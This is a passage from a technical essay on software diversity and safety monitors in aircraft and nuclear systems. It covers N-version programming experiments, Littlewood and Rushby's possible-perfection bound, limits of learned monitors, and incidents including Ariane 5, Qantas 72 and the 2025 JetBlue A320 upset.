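Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the programs were small, the development process was casual and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said a more disciplined study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results.

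In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested for independence, because it counted identical faults in the programs rather than checking whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated pieces of code had often caused failures on the same input.

They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Even there, identical faults made up a larger share of the faults found as testing went on. The researchers found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, and another among the 11 they found afterwards.

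The reply is persuasive on these points, and a larger experiment supports it. Dave Eckhardt of NASA led *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson report that the study followed a method close to UCLA's, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

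The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because all these experiments relied on students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson conceded that they did not know whether their result would extend to other software, but they doubted that professionals would do better. One of their participants, who had more than ten years of professional experience, wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none.

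Extra versions also helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs with majority voting. In the NASA experiment, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. These improvements, of about 17 and 30 times, are worthwhile but far smaller than they would be if the versions failed independently.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

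In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why programs can fail on the same input even when their programmers never communicate. They considered all the programs that competent people might write for a task and defined *θ*(*x*) as the proportion that would fail on input *x*. *θ* is near zero for an easy input and higher for a hard one.

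The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of *θ*. Two programs, chosen separately, both fail on a given input with probability *θ*², so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of *θ*². By the definition of variance:

chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and separately written programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

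For example, suppose that 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining 1%, the hard inputs, causes a tenth of programs to fail. A typical program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, so they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 in a million. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failure rises from 0.1% to 10%.

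Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect majority voting for one plausible distribution of difficulty, with an average failure probability of two in ten thousand. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it would take 17.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The chance that both versions fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between the two patterns, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than they would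 if their failures were independent.

In the following table, each version again finds 1% of inputs hard and fails on a tenth of those.

| Relation between the two versions | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| The same inputs are hard for both | 100 |
| A tenth of each version's hard inputs are also hard for the other | 10 |
| Failures are independent | 1 |
| No input is hard for both | 0 |

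For the straight-line test, a second program could use a different method, such as calculating the area of the triangle that the three points form and checking whether it is zero. It would never calculate an angle, so its author could not forget the 180-degree case. It would have rounding problems of its own, but probably on different inputs.

Different data can help in a similar way. Ammann and Knight took inputs on which some of the 27 programs had failed, altered the values slightly, and ran those programs again. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

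The model gives designers a reason to choose deliberately different methods instead of just separating two teams. They can't use it to calculate how much a particular pair gains from the difference, because nobody knows the pattern of difficulty for a real flight-control task. Testing can't measure the gain either at the low failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low rates.

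### Does a simpler check escape the problem?

When a monitor checks only a simple property, such as bank angle, an input that makes the original calculation difficult may pose no difficulty for the check. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the calculation and the check are about as different as two methods can be. Littlewood and colleagues still regard the central question for simple checks, as for full second versions, as how likely the defensive code is to fail at the same time as the software it guards.

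Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, studied this with programs from the anti-missile experiment. They asked 24 programmers to write checks, first from the specification alone and then after seeing the code of an existing program. The programmers differed greatly in how effective their checks were. Some checks were in the wrong place in the program and so missed errors, and many raised false alarms. Checks based on the specification alone were generally less effective than those checks combined with others based on the code.

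Even so, the checks exposed faults that a million tests with voting among 28 versions had missed. They found these faults by examining the program's intermediate values, while voting compared only the final results. An active monitor doesn't fully share this advantage, because a monitor on a separate chip usually receives only the primary function's inputs and outputs. Giving it access to intermediate values would make it more dependent on the design it is supposed to check.

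A later study, *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005), examined checks on outputs alone, using thousands of programs that contestants had written to the same specifications for a programming competition. The checks helped unreliable programs most. For more reliable programs, they brought relatively little benefit compared with running several different versions, which costs more. This is a problem for designers of safety-critical systems, whose primary functions are already fairly reliable. However, a contest program fails if its answer is wrong in any way, whereas a safety monitor has to catch only dangerous errors, so a well-chosen safety limit may do better than these results suggest.

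A simpler check has less room for mistakes of its own, but by design it catches fewer of the primary function's errors. In the European flight-control tests, for example, the wrongly activated pitch protection often went undetected because the aircraft stayed within every limit. An error that the check permits affects the pair in the same way as one that the monitor misses because of a fault.

Even a simple monitor can fail together with the primary function if the cause lies outside the check itself. A limit on bank angle is useless if the monitor gets its bank angle from the same faulty sensor as the primary function. The limit may also rest on the same misunderstanding of the aircraft as the control law. Littlewood and Rushby recommend deriving the properties that the monitor checks directly from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, because the detailed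 requirements for a subsystem are often wrong. This keeps many mistakes in those requirements out of the monitor, but it does not protect against a hazard that the safety case has overlooked. They treat the correctness of the chosen properties as a further source of uncertainty.

The greatest advantage of a simple monitor may be that engineers can examine it thoroughly enough to argue that it has no dangerous faults. If it has none, it cannot fail on the same inputs as the primary function, however hard those inputs are.

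## How much safety can the pair claim?

Even a monitor with no design faults can break down, and a working monitor can miss failures of the primary function. A short calculation shows how much each problem matters.

Suppose a primary function fails dangerously once in 100,000 flight hours, and its monitor fails silently once in a million. Technicians test the monitor every 1,000 hours and repair it if it has failed. A failure can occur at any point between two tests, so a failed monitor stays in service for 500 hours on average. The monitor is therefore out of action for 500 hours in every million, or 0.05% of the time. The primary function fails dangerously while the monitor is out of action at a combined rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

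If the monitor's coverage is 99%, it also misses one dangerous failure in a hundred while it is working. That adds 10⁻⁷ an hour, or 100 failures in a billion hours, which is 20 times the contribution from dead monitors. For a primary function that fails at rate λ_P, and a monitor with coverage *c* that fails at rate λ_M and undergoes a test every *T* hours, the general formula is:

rate of undetected failures ≈ λ_P × [(1 − *c*) + λ_M × *T* / 2]

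The table applies it to the same pair with other test intervals and coverage.

| Coverage | Interval between monitor tests | Failures per billion hours while the monitor is dead | Failures per billion hours that a working monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 hours | 5 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 hours | 0.05 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 hours | 5 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 10 hours | 0.05 | 1 |
| 99% | No test in 100,000 hours | about 480 | about 95 |

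Testing the monitor more often makes little difference once the interval is reasonably short, but if the monitor is never tested, latent faults become the main danger. Only the pair with 99.99% coverage and frequent tests comes close to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby derive that limit from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, every one of those hundred failures must be rarer than one in a billion hours for none to be expected across the fleet.

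Multiplying the two failure rates is reasonable here because the calculation concerns broken parts in separate electronics. Coverage is harder to establish. Engineers can list the ways a circuit can break and check which of them the monitor detects, but they can't list design faults they haven't noticed.

### Why two failure probabilities do not multiply

Littlewood and Rushby use the example of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England with two protection systems. The primary system runs on software and the secondary is hard-wired, and either can shut the reactor down. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to be shut down, and a system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to act on a randomly chosen demand.

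The primary system also tests its own hardware and manages its spare channels, so its software is about 100,000 lines long. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all this code was correct, so the safety case instead needed a probability of failure on demand of at most one in 1,000. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer in the British Parliament, reports that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation without an acceptable safety case, including independent assessment of the design. Newer designs still use this arrangement, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation judged the hardware-based secondary protection of the UK HPR1000 reactor to be adequately diverse.

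It is unsafe to calculate how often both systems will fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. If each failed on one demand in 1,000, this would give one in a million for the pair. The experiments with separately written programs showed the problem for software, and it also arises when one channel contains no software. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) gives an artificial example with six classes of demand. The software fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. The three rarest classes also make up one demand in 1,000, and on these the hardware-only channel fails 0.7 to 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% for the most common class.

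If the software's failures are spread evenly over all demands, the pair fails on 0.68 demands in a million. If they are concentrated in the three rare classes, the pair fails on 7.3 in a million, almost 11 times as many. The software's average failure probability is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the average can't distinguish them. Engineers usually know how the hardware's reliability varies between classes of demand, because it depends on which pumps and valves each class needs. The method uses this knowledge to find the worst possible distribution of software failures.

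Some safety cases multiply the two figures anyway, on the grounds that each is deliberately pessimistic. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, call this comparing apples and oranges. Nobody knows whether the pessimism is large enough to offset the tendency of the two channels to fail together.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by making a different kind of claim about the simpler channel. They assume that channel A, which is complex, will sometimes fail, but that channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in service. They define a critical failure as one that violates the safety properties in the system's safety case, so B can depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways and still count as perfect.

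Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so an assessor gives a probability that it is imperfect. One way to interpret this number is to imagine all the versions of B that the same development process might have produced. The probability of imperfection is then the proportion of these versions that contain at least one dangerous fault.

If *p*_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand and *p*_B is the probability that B is imperfect, then:

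probability that the system fails on a random demand ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The proof starts from the four possible combinations.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | System is safe | System is safe |
| A fails | System is safe | System may fail |

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Because no one knows how often an imperfect B would fail, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

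The last step is to show that these two events are independent. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, and is the same for every demand. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The probability of both events is then *p*_A × *p*_B, which completes the proof.

This step would not work if B's figure were a probability of failure on demand, because a demand that is hard for B may also be hard for A.

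For example, suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Out of 100 possible versions of B, 99 are perfect, and a system using any of them never fails. The hundredth contains a fault, and a system using it fails at most as often as A. The average failure rate over all 100 is therefore at most one in 100,000 demands.

The bound of about one failure in 100,000 demands is an average over two possibilities. The system actually built will probably never fail from a design fault, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is no better than A alone. This affects predictions over a system's lifetime. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reactor might face two demands a year for 50 years. Over those 100 demands, the chance of at least one system failure is just under 1 in 1,000. However many demands follow, that chance can never exceed 1 in 100, because the system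 can fail from a design fault only if B is imperfect.

### What the assessor doesn't know

The theorem takes *p*_A and *p*_B as known, but an assessor can only estimate them. Littlewood and Rushby separate uncertainty about such values from the uncertainty that remains even when the values are known. For example, further tosses of a coin help to show whether it is fair, but nobody can predict the next toss even if they know that it is. The proof deals only with this unpredictability, so the assessor still has to account for uncertainty about *p*_A and *p*_B.

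The assessor's estimates may be linked even though the events are independent. If A fails during testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and so lose confidence in B as well. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the task well or badly. If they understood it well, *p*_A is 0.0001 and *p*_B is 0.001. If they understood it badly, *p*_A is 0.0019 and *p*_B is 0.019. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the product is 1.8 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 from multiplying the averages.

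Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from causes that could affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They therefore set aside a probability *C* that a common cause exists, and assume that the system is then certain to fail:

probability of system failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

*P*_A and *P*_B are now the assessor's average estimates when there is no common cause. With *C* at one in 100,000, *P*_A at one in 1,000 and *P*_B at one in 100, the result is about two in 100,000.

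The claimed probability of failure cannot be lower than *C*. If *P*_A and *P*_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the system's total would still be about one in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept a probabilistic claim stronger than one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for a single system, and Littlewood and Rushby chose their value of *C* with these limits in mind. They concede that the result may be a warning against claiming ultra-high reliability, or may only show that *C* is too crude for systems that need it.

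Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, found a way to do without *C*. The assessor states a claim about each channel and a degree of doubt about each claim, without having to say how the doubts are related. Multiplying the two claimed bounds gives a bound for the system, and adding the two doubts gives the most doubt the assessor need have about it. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that *p*_A is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that *p*_B is below one in 100 can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in ten million.

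The method gives a much weaker result for the average probability of failure. With the same inputs, the bound is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands, because the assessor has said nothing about what happens if the claims are wrong. In the worst case, both claims are wrong together, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect, so the 5% doubt accounts for nearly all of the bound. An assessor who is also certain that *p*_A is no worse than one in 1,000, and *p*_B no worse than one in ten, can reduce the bound to about five in a million. Being certain of how bad the channels could be lowers the bound far more than strengthening the original claims.

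### Who can justify a number for imperfection?

The figure for A can come from testing. About 4,600 consecutive successes on randomly chosen demands give 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 46,000 successes, and Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of such testing near that level. The test demands must reflect those that occur in service, and the testers need a reliable way to tell whether each response was right.

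Assessors of B would rely mainly on the design's simplicity, formal proofs that the program satisfies its specification, and tests that reveal no failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but they admit they "really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice". They had hoped long failure-free service would steadily strengthen the case for perfection.

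Later work, partly by the same researchers, weakened that hope. A channel may pass every test because it is perfect, or because it has a fault so rarely triggered that the tests missed it. Zhao and colleagues report that even an infinite number of successes may not raise confidence that the channel is perfect if the assessor starts with only a few limited beliefs.

They therefore propose a weaker claim, which they call quasi-perfection. A quasi-perfect channel may have a fault, but its probability of failure on demand is below a limit *ε*, small enough that it will probably never fail in service. For a reactor that faces 100 demands in its life, an *ε* of one in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance of no failure. If *p*_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

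probability of system failure ≤ *ε* × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The extra term allows for a rare fault in B. With that allowance, successful tests can provide much stronger evidence. The next table gives the paper's illustrative results, with *ε* at one in a million. The lower starting confidence, 22%, is loosely based on the anti-missile experiment, in which 6 of the 27 programs never failed.

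| Starting confidence in perfection | Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the chance that B is not perfect | Upper bound on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 100,000 | 76% | 74% |
| 22% | 10 million | 76% | 0.014% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 10 million | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

The improvement appears only after far more tests than most developers could run. With 100,000 tests, the starting confidence still determines the answer.

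Those results also assume that the tests are independent, but many tests may exercise the program in nearly the same way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines a reactor protection system whose tests may be correlated like this. A very long run of successes could mean either that the system has no faults or that the tests are so closely correlated that they amount to a single test. More successes of the same kind can't settle which is true. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues this work by calculating the worst case consistent with an assessor's partial beliefs, including when some tests have failed.

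A reviewer of Zhao's paper objected that the method still asks assessors to speculate. The reviewer argued that assessors who won't commit to a full probability distribution may be no more willing to commit to two or three points on it when they could face legal consequences for an error. Zhao and colleagues reply that a few points are much easier to judge, and that an assessor who can't supply even those should refuse to make a claim. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. If a developer has no such record, the probability of imperfection is largely a matter of expert judgement.

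### From reactors to aircraft monitors

A reactor protection system waits for rare demands, whereas the primary function on an aircraft works continuously. Burns and Littlewood (2010), in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extended the approach to real-time systems with two channels. Littlewood and Rushby adapted it to monitored aircraft systems by replacing A's probability of failure on demand with a failure rate. The pair fails dangerously when the primary function violates a safety property and the monitor doesn't detect it:

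rate of missed failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*_B1

*F*_A is the primary function's dangerous failure rate, and *P*_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation. If the primary function fails once in 100,000 hours and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has such a fault, the second term is their product, 10 failures in a billion hours. *M*₁ covers failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor. If a shared sensor misleads both 100 times in a billion hours, *M*₁ is ten times as large as the second term, and further work on the monitor's software would improve safety very little.

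Littlewood and Rushby see their result as a mathematical basis for pairing a level A monitor with a level C primary function. They think the extra rigour of level A is best understood as evidence that the software may be perfect.

The monitor also introduces a danger of its own, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. In a reactor, the second protection system adds unwanted shutdowns to those that the first already causes. On an aircraft, only the monitor can raise the alarm, so unwanted activations come from the monitor or from something it shares with the primary function:

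rate of unwanted activations ≤ *M*₂ + *F*_B2 × *P*_B2

*P*_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause a false alarm, *F*_B2 is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise one, and *M*₂ covers shared mechanisms. A monitor can be perfect with respect to false alarms but not with respect to detecting failures, or the reverse. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm causes no false alarms but misses every failure.

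Littlewood and Rushby suggest that testing could show *F*_B2 to be about one in 1,000, and that one in 1,000 might then be enough for *P*_B2 as well. If *F*_B2 is an hourly rate, the product is one unwanted activation in a million hours, or 1,000 in a billion. That is 100 times the rate of missed failures in the example above, so the design is acceptable only if an unwanted activation does little harm. To compare designs, they multiply each rate by the cost of its worst consequence and add the results:

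risk per hour ≤ *c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*_B1) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *F*_B2 × *P*_B2)

Here *c*₁ is the cost of a missed failure and *c*₂ is the cost of an unwanted activation. If an alarm only prompts the pilots to run a fuel checklist, *c*₂ is small. If it disconnects a function the crew needs at that moment, *c*₂ may be close to *c*₁, and the designers then need a much stronger claim that the monitor will not raise false alarms.

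### When the safety property is wrong

A perfect monitor detects every violation of the property it checks, but that property may be a poor indicator of danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 checked whether the data on an avionics bus, a shared data link, were physically plausible. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as evidence of a faulty bus, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the bus, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

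Littlewood and Rushby point out that this monitor did what its designers had specified, so a lower probability of imperfection would not have helped. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there. A fault-tolerant bus, or checksums that reveal corrupted data directly, would have been better.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had the opposite problem. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fuel-control computer had calculated the right pump commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. An abnormal distribution would have appeared much earlier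 in the flight, and they expected this monitor to raise few false alarms.

They considered including the quality of the property in the monitor's probability of imperfection, but decided against it because how well a property indicates danger varies from one situation to another. That makes it a matter of reliability, whereas perfection has to hold in every situation. This limits the theorem considerably. The property may be a poor indicator of danger in the same unusual situations in which the primary function fails, and a stall could be one of them. In that case, one can't simply multiply the two probabilities.

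A flawless program could have carried out all 24 checks from the European flight-control tests and still missed most of the mistaken activations of the pitch protection. In the theorem, a claim of perfection covers faults in the monitor, but coverage also includes dangerous failures that the chosen properties don't describe. Those failures need a separate argument in the safety case.

### Why a learned monitor cannot be "possibly perfect"

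Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that a neural network monitor could not support the claim that Littlewood and Rushby's theorem needs, which is that the monitor is possibly perfect. In machine learning, they write, "the failures are too easy to find", and a possibly perfect model is unlikely to exist for any real-world application. A neural network is still attractive as a monitor because it might recognise dangers that no engineer can describe in a simple rule.

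They give several reasons. A claim of perfection needs a statement of what counts as failure, but developers usually turn to machine learning because they can't write one, and rely on examples instead. Some of the examples may not have a single right answer, as when two people label the same image differently. Verification is also much harder. Traditional methods are already hard to apply to programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks typically have millions or billions of neurons. Tools that prove a network's output stable under small changes to its input can handle only a limited number of neurons, or changes to only a few of the inputs.

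If a test reveals even one failure in channel B during its final assessment, the claim no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that the developers must replace the channel entirely. Retraining a network on the input it failed on would not restore the claim, because the retrained network is a new one that probably fails on other inputs.

If a monitor has a known failure, *p*_B is 1. The bound then equals *p*_A, the failure probability of the primary function alone, so under the theorem a learned monitor adds nothing to the safety claim. Quasi-perfection doesn't help either, unless the network fails so rarely that it would probably complete its service life without an error.

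Developers can still measure a learned monitor's average failure probability. Suppose it misses one danger in 100, and the primary function fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the pair fails on one demand in 100,000. If the monitor misses every input on which the primary function fails, the pair fails on one demand in 1,000, as if there were no monitor. The true figure may be much closer to one in 100,000, but developers can't establish that from the two averages alone.

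The argument is about plausibility, and it is weakest for a very small network with few inputs and a precisely stated safety property, because existing tools may be able to verify such a network completely. It also doesn't rule out using a learned component as the primary function. The theorem already assumes that channel A will sometimes fail and requires only its failure probability, which testing can establish down to about one in 10,000 if the test conditions match those in service.

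## What have accidents and years of service shown about monitors?

Concorde's autopilot computers paired a command channel with a monitoring channel, a design Airbus airliners have used since the 1980s. Most public information about how these pairs have performed comes from the designers' own summaries and from investigations of flights that went wrong.

### Airbus flights that lost a whole type of computer

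By 2006, the fly-by-wire Airbus family had flown more than 40 million hours. Traverse and colleagues, writing as its designers, called this experience satisfactory and described two flights on which every computer of one type stopped working.

The A320 has two elevator-aileron computers (ELACs), which run the elaborate control laws, and a set of simpler spoiler-elevator computers (SECs), which can also move the elevators. On one flight the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose and both ELACs stopped working. One batch of these computers contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. The SECs had a different design and remained available. On an A340 flight, a very unusual hardware failure in a single component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers. The secondary computers again provided backup, and a reset restored the primary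 ones.

Engineers usually assume that physical faults strike redundant copies independently, but this was not true on either flight. A different type of computer did not share the weakness, as engineers had assumed. Airbus had added the second type mainly to protect against design errors, but it also proved useful against heat and a hardware failure.

In both flights, the computers stopped and others took over, which is good evidence for fitting a dissimilar fallback. Neither flight tested whether the monitoring channel would catch a wrong command, so we can infer little from them about how many the monitors would detect.

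Dissimilarity also takes effort to preserve. As the number of component suppliers shrank, two teams that chose their parts separately became more likely to choose some of the same ones, so Airbus had the teams coordinate to choose different components.

### Shutdowns that removed every copy

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured its motion. Each unit checked its own calculations and shut down if it detected an error, so that the other could take over. The designers intended this arrangement to handle random hardware faults.

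The Ariane 5 error was a design fault. According to the official inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, the software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the number never reached that limit during the relevant part of the flight. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity much faster, so the number exceeded the limit.

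Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) report in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that the active unit detected the overflow and shut down as designed, but the backup had already shut down for the same reason. The design had wrongly assumed that one unit would be healthy when the other was not.

Shutting down was also the wrong response. A rocket can't fly without attitude data, so losing the data was as dangerous as receiving wrong data. The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swivelled to their limits. The calculation that overflowed was needed only to align the units before launch, so ignoring the error would have been safer than shutting down.

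Air traffic control in the United Kingdom had a similar failure in 2014. The national provider, NATS, kept a secondary flight server ready in case the primary one failed. When a latent software fault made the primary server shut down, the secondary hit the same fault and shut down too. Ashmore and colleagues report that the outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

In both cases the software really had gone wrong, but on 14 June 2020 a false alarm had the same effect on an Airbus A330. All three primary flight-control computers failed almost simultaneously as China Airlines Flight 202 touched down in Taipei. Their failure disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked by hand and, according to Ashmore and colleagues, stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

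The Taiwan Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to the comparison between the command and monitoring channels. At touchdown, the computers were switching from the flight control law to the ground law while the pilot was pressing the rudder pedals, and the two channels were unusually far out of sync. Their rudder commands therefore differed by more than the threshold, although neither channel was broken. All three computers made the same comparison under the same conditions and disconnected.

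A false alarm in one computer would have been only a nuisance if another could have taken over, but the standby computers shared the monitor's weakness. Aircraft running the same software had completed more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known case.

### Qantas Flight 72

Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth on 7 October 2008 when it suddenly pitched down. It did so again less than three minutes later. The aircraft had a flawed data filter with no diverse backup. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011).

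Three units supply the A330 with air data. One had begun to mix brief, wildly wrong values with its normal readings, and its self-tests did not detect the problem. Some of the wrong values put the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, at about 50 degrees when it was actually about 2 degrees.

The flight-control computers had a filter to catch bad readings of this kind. If one of the readings in use differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The filter dealt with a single short spike, which would end before the 1.2 seconds were up, and with a lasting fault, which would lead to rejection.

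The filter could not handle two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first was too brief to make the computers reject the unit, but it started the holding period. The second arrived just as that period ended, and the computers treated it as valid data. The stall protections then pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was far from stalling.

The confirmation time and the holding period were each sensible precautions, but together they could let through an intermittent fault, though only one with particular timing. Comparing the two channels could not catch such a fault if both channels started from the same filtered value.

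The bureau knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Airbus redesigned the filter.

### The JetBlue A320 upset of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants.

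According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation authority BEA, the movement "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover" and lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's maintenance report, which lists a pitch fault message for ELAC 2. Technicians used flight data to identify that computer as the cause, and they replaced it. It is unclear from the quoted report whether the message came before or after the aircraft began to move.

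Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the vulnerability affected one version of the hardware, ELAC B, when it ran software standard L104. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware was not vulnerable, so airlines had to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus allowed three working hours for the job on each aircraft. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need it.

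L104 was itself a safety upgrade, and Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among measures to reduce loss of control in flight. L104 kept the protections against extreme manoeuvres available after certain double failures and limited how far the pilot could raise the nose in one of the degraded control modes.

Radiation can cause a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle flips a bit in a memory cell or processor register. A separate monitoring channel should catch this kind of random hardware fault. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing list post, safety engineer Jepson (2025) asked why the flight control system was susceptible to a single event when redundant hardware usually protects against that.

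The official documents don't answer this question. The preliminary NTSB account lists a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor and describes the investigation as ongoing. Investigators had the ELACs examined at Thales, their manufacturer, and sent other components to the companies that made them. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on 8 July, still described the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. It continued to bar L104 but allowed later approved ELAC standards as well as L103+. Airbus has identified a vulnerability and removed it from the fleet, but that does not prove that radiation caused this upset.

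Outside engineers have offered guesses. In the same mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2025) wrote that he could see how software makes a computer more resilient to radiation, but had trouble seeing how it could make one more susceptible, unless someone had removed protective code. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 introduced functions that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect its own data.

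Daniels, who helped write DO-178C and worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, says the software kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If radiation corrupted one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. This protection is necessary even with error-correcting memory, which can't repair an upset inside the processor.

If Daniels is right, the comparison between channels did not fail, because it did not cover the new functions. The published facts could also mean that the comparison tripped only after the elevators had moved, or that the handover itself disturbed the elevators. All three explanations are conjecture.

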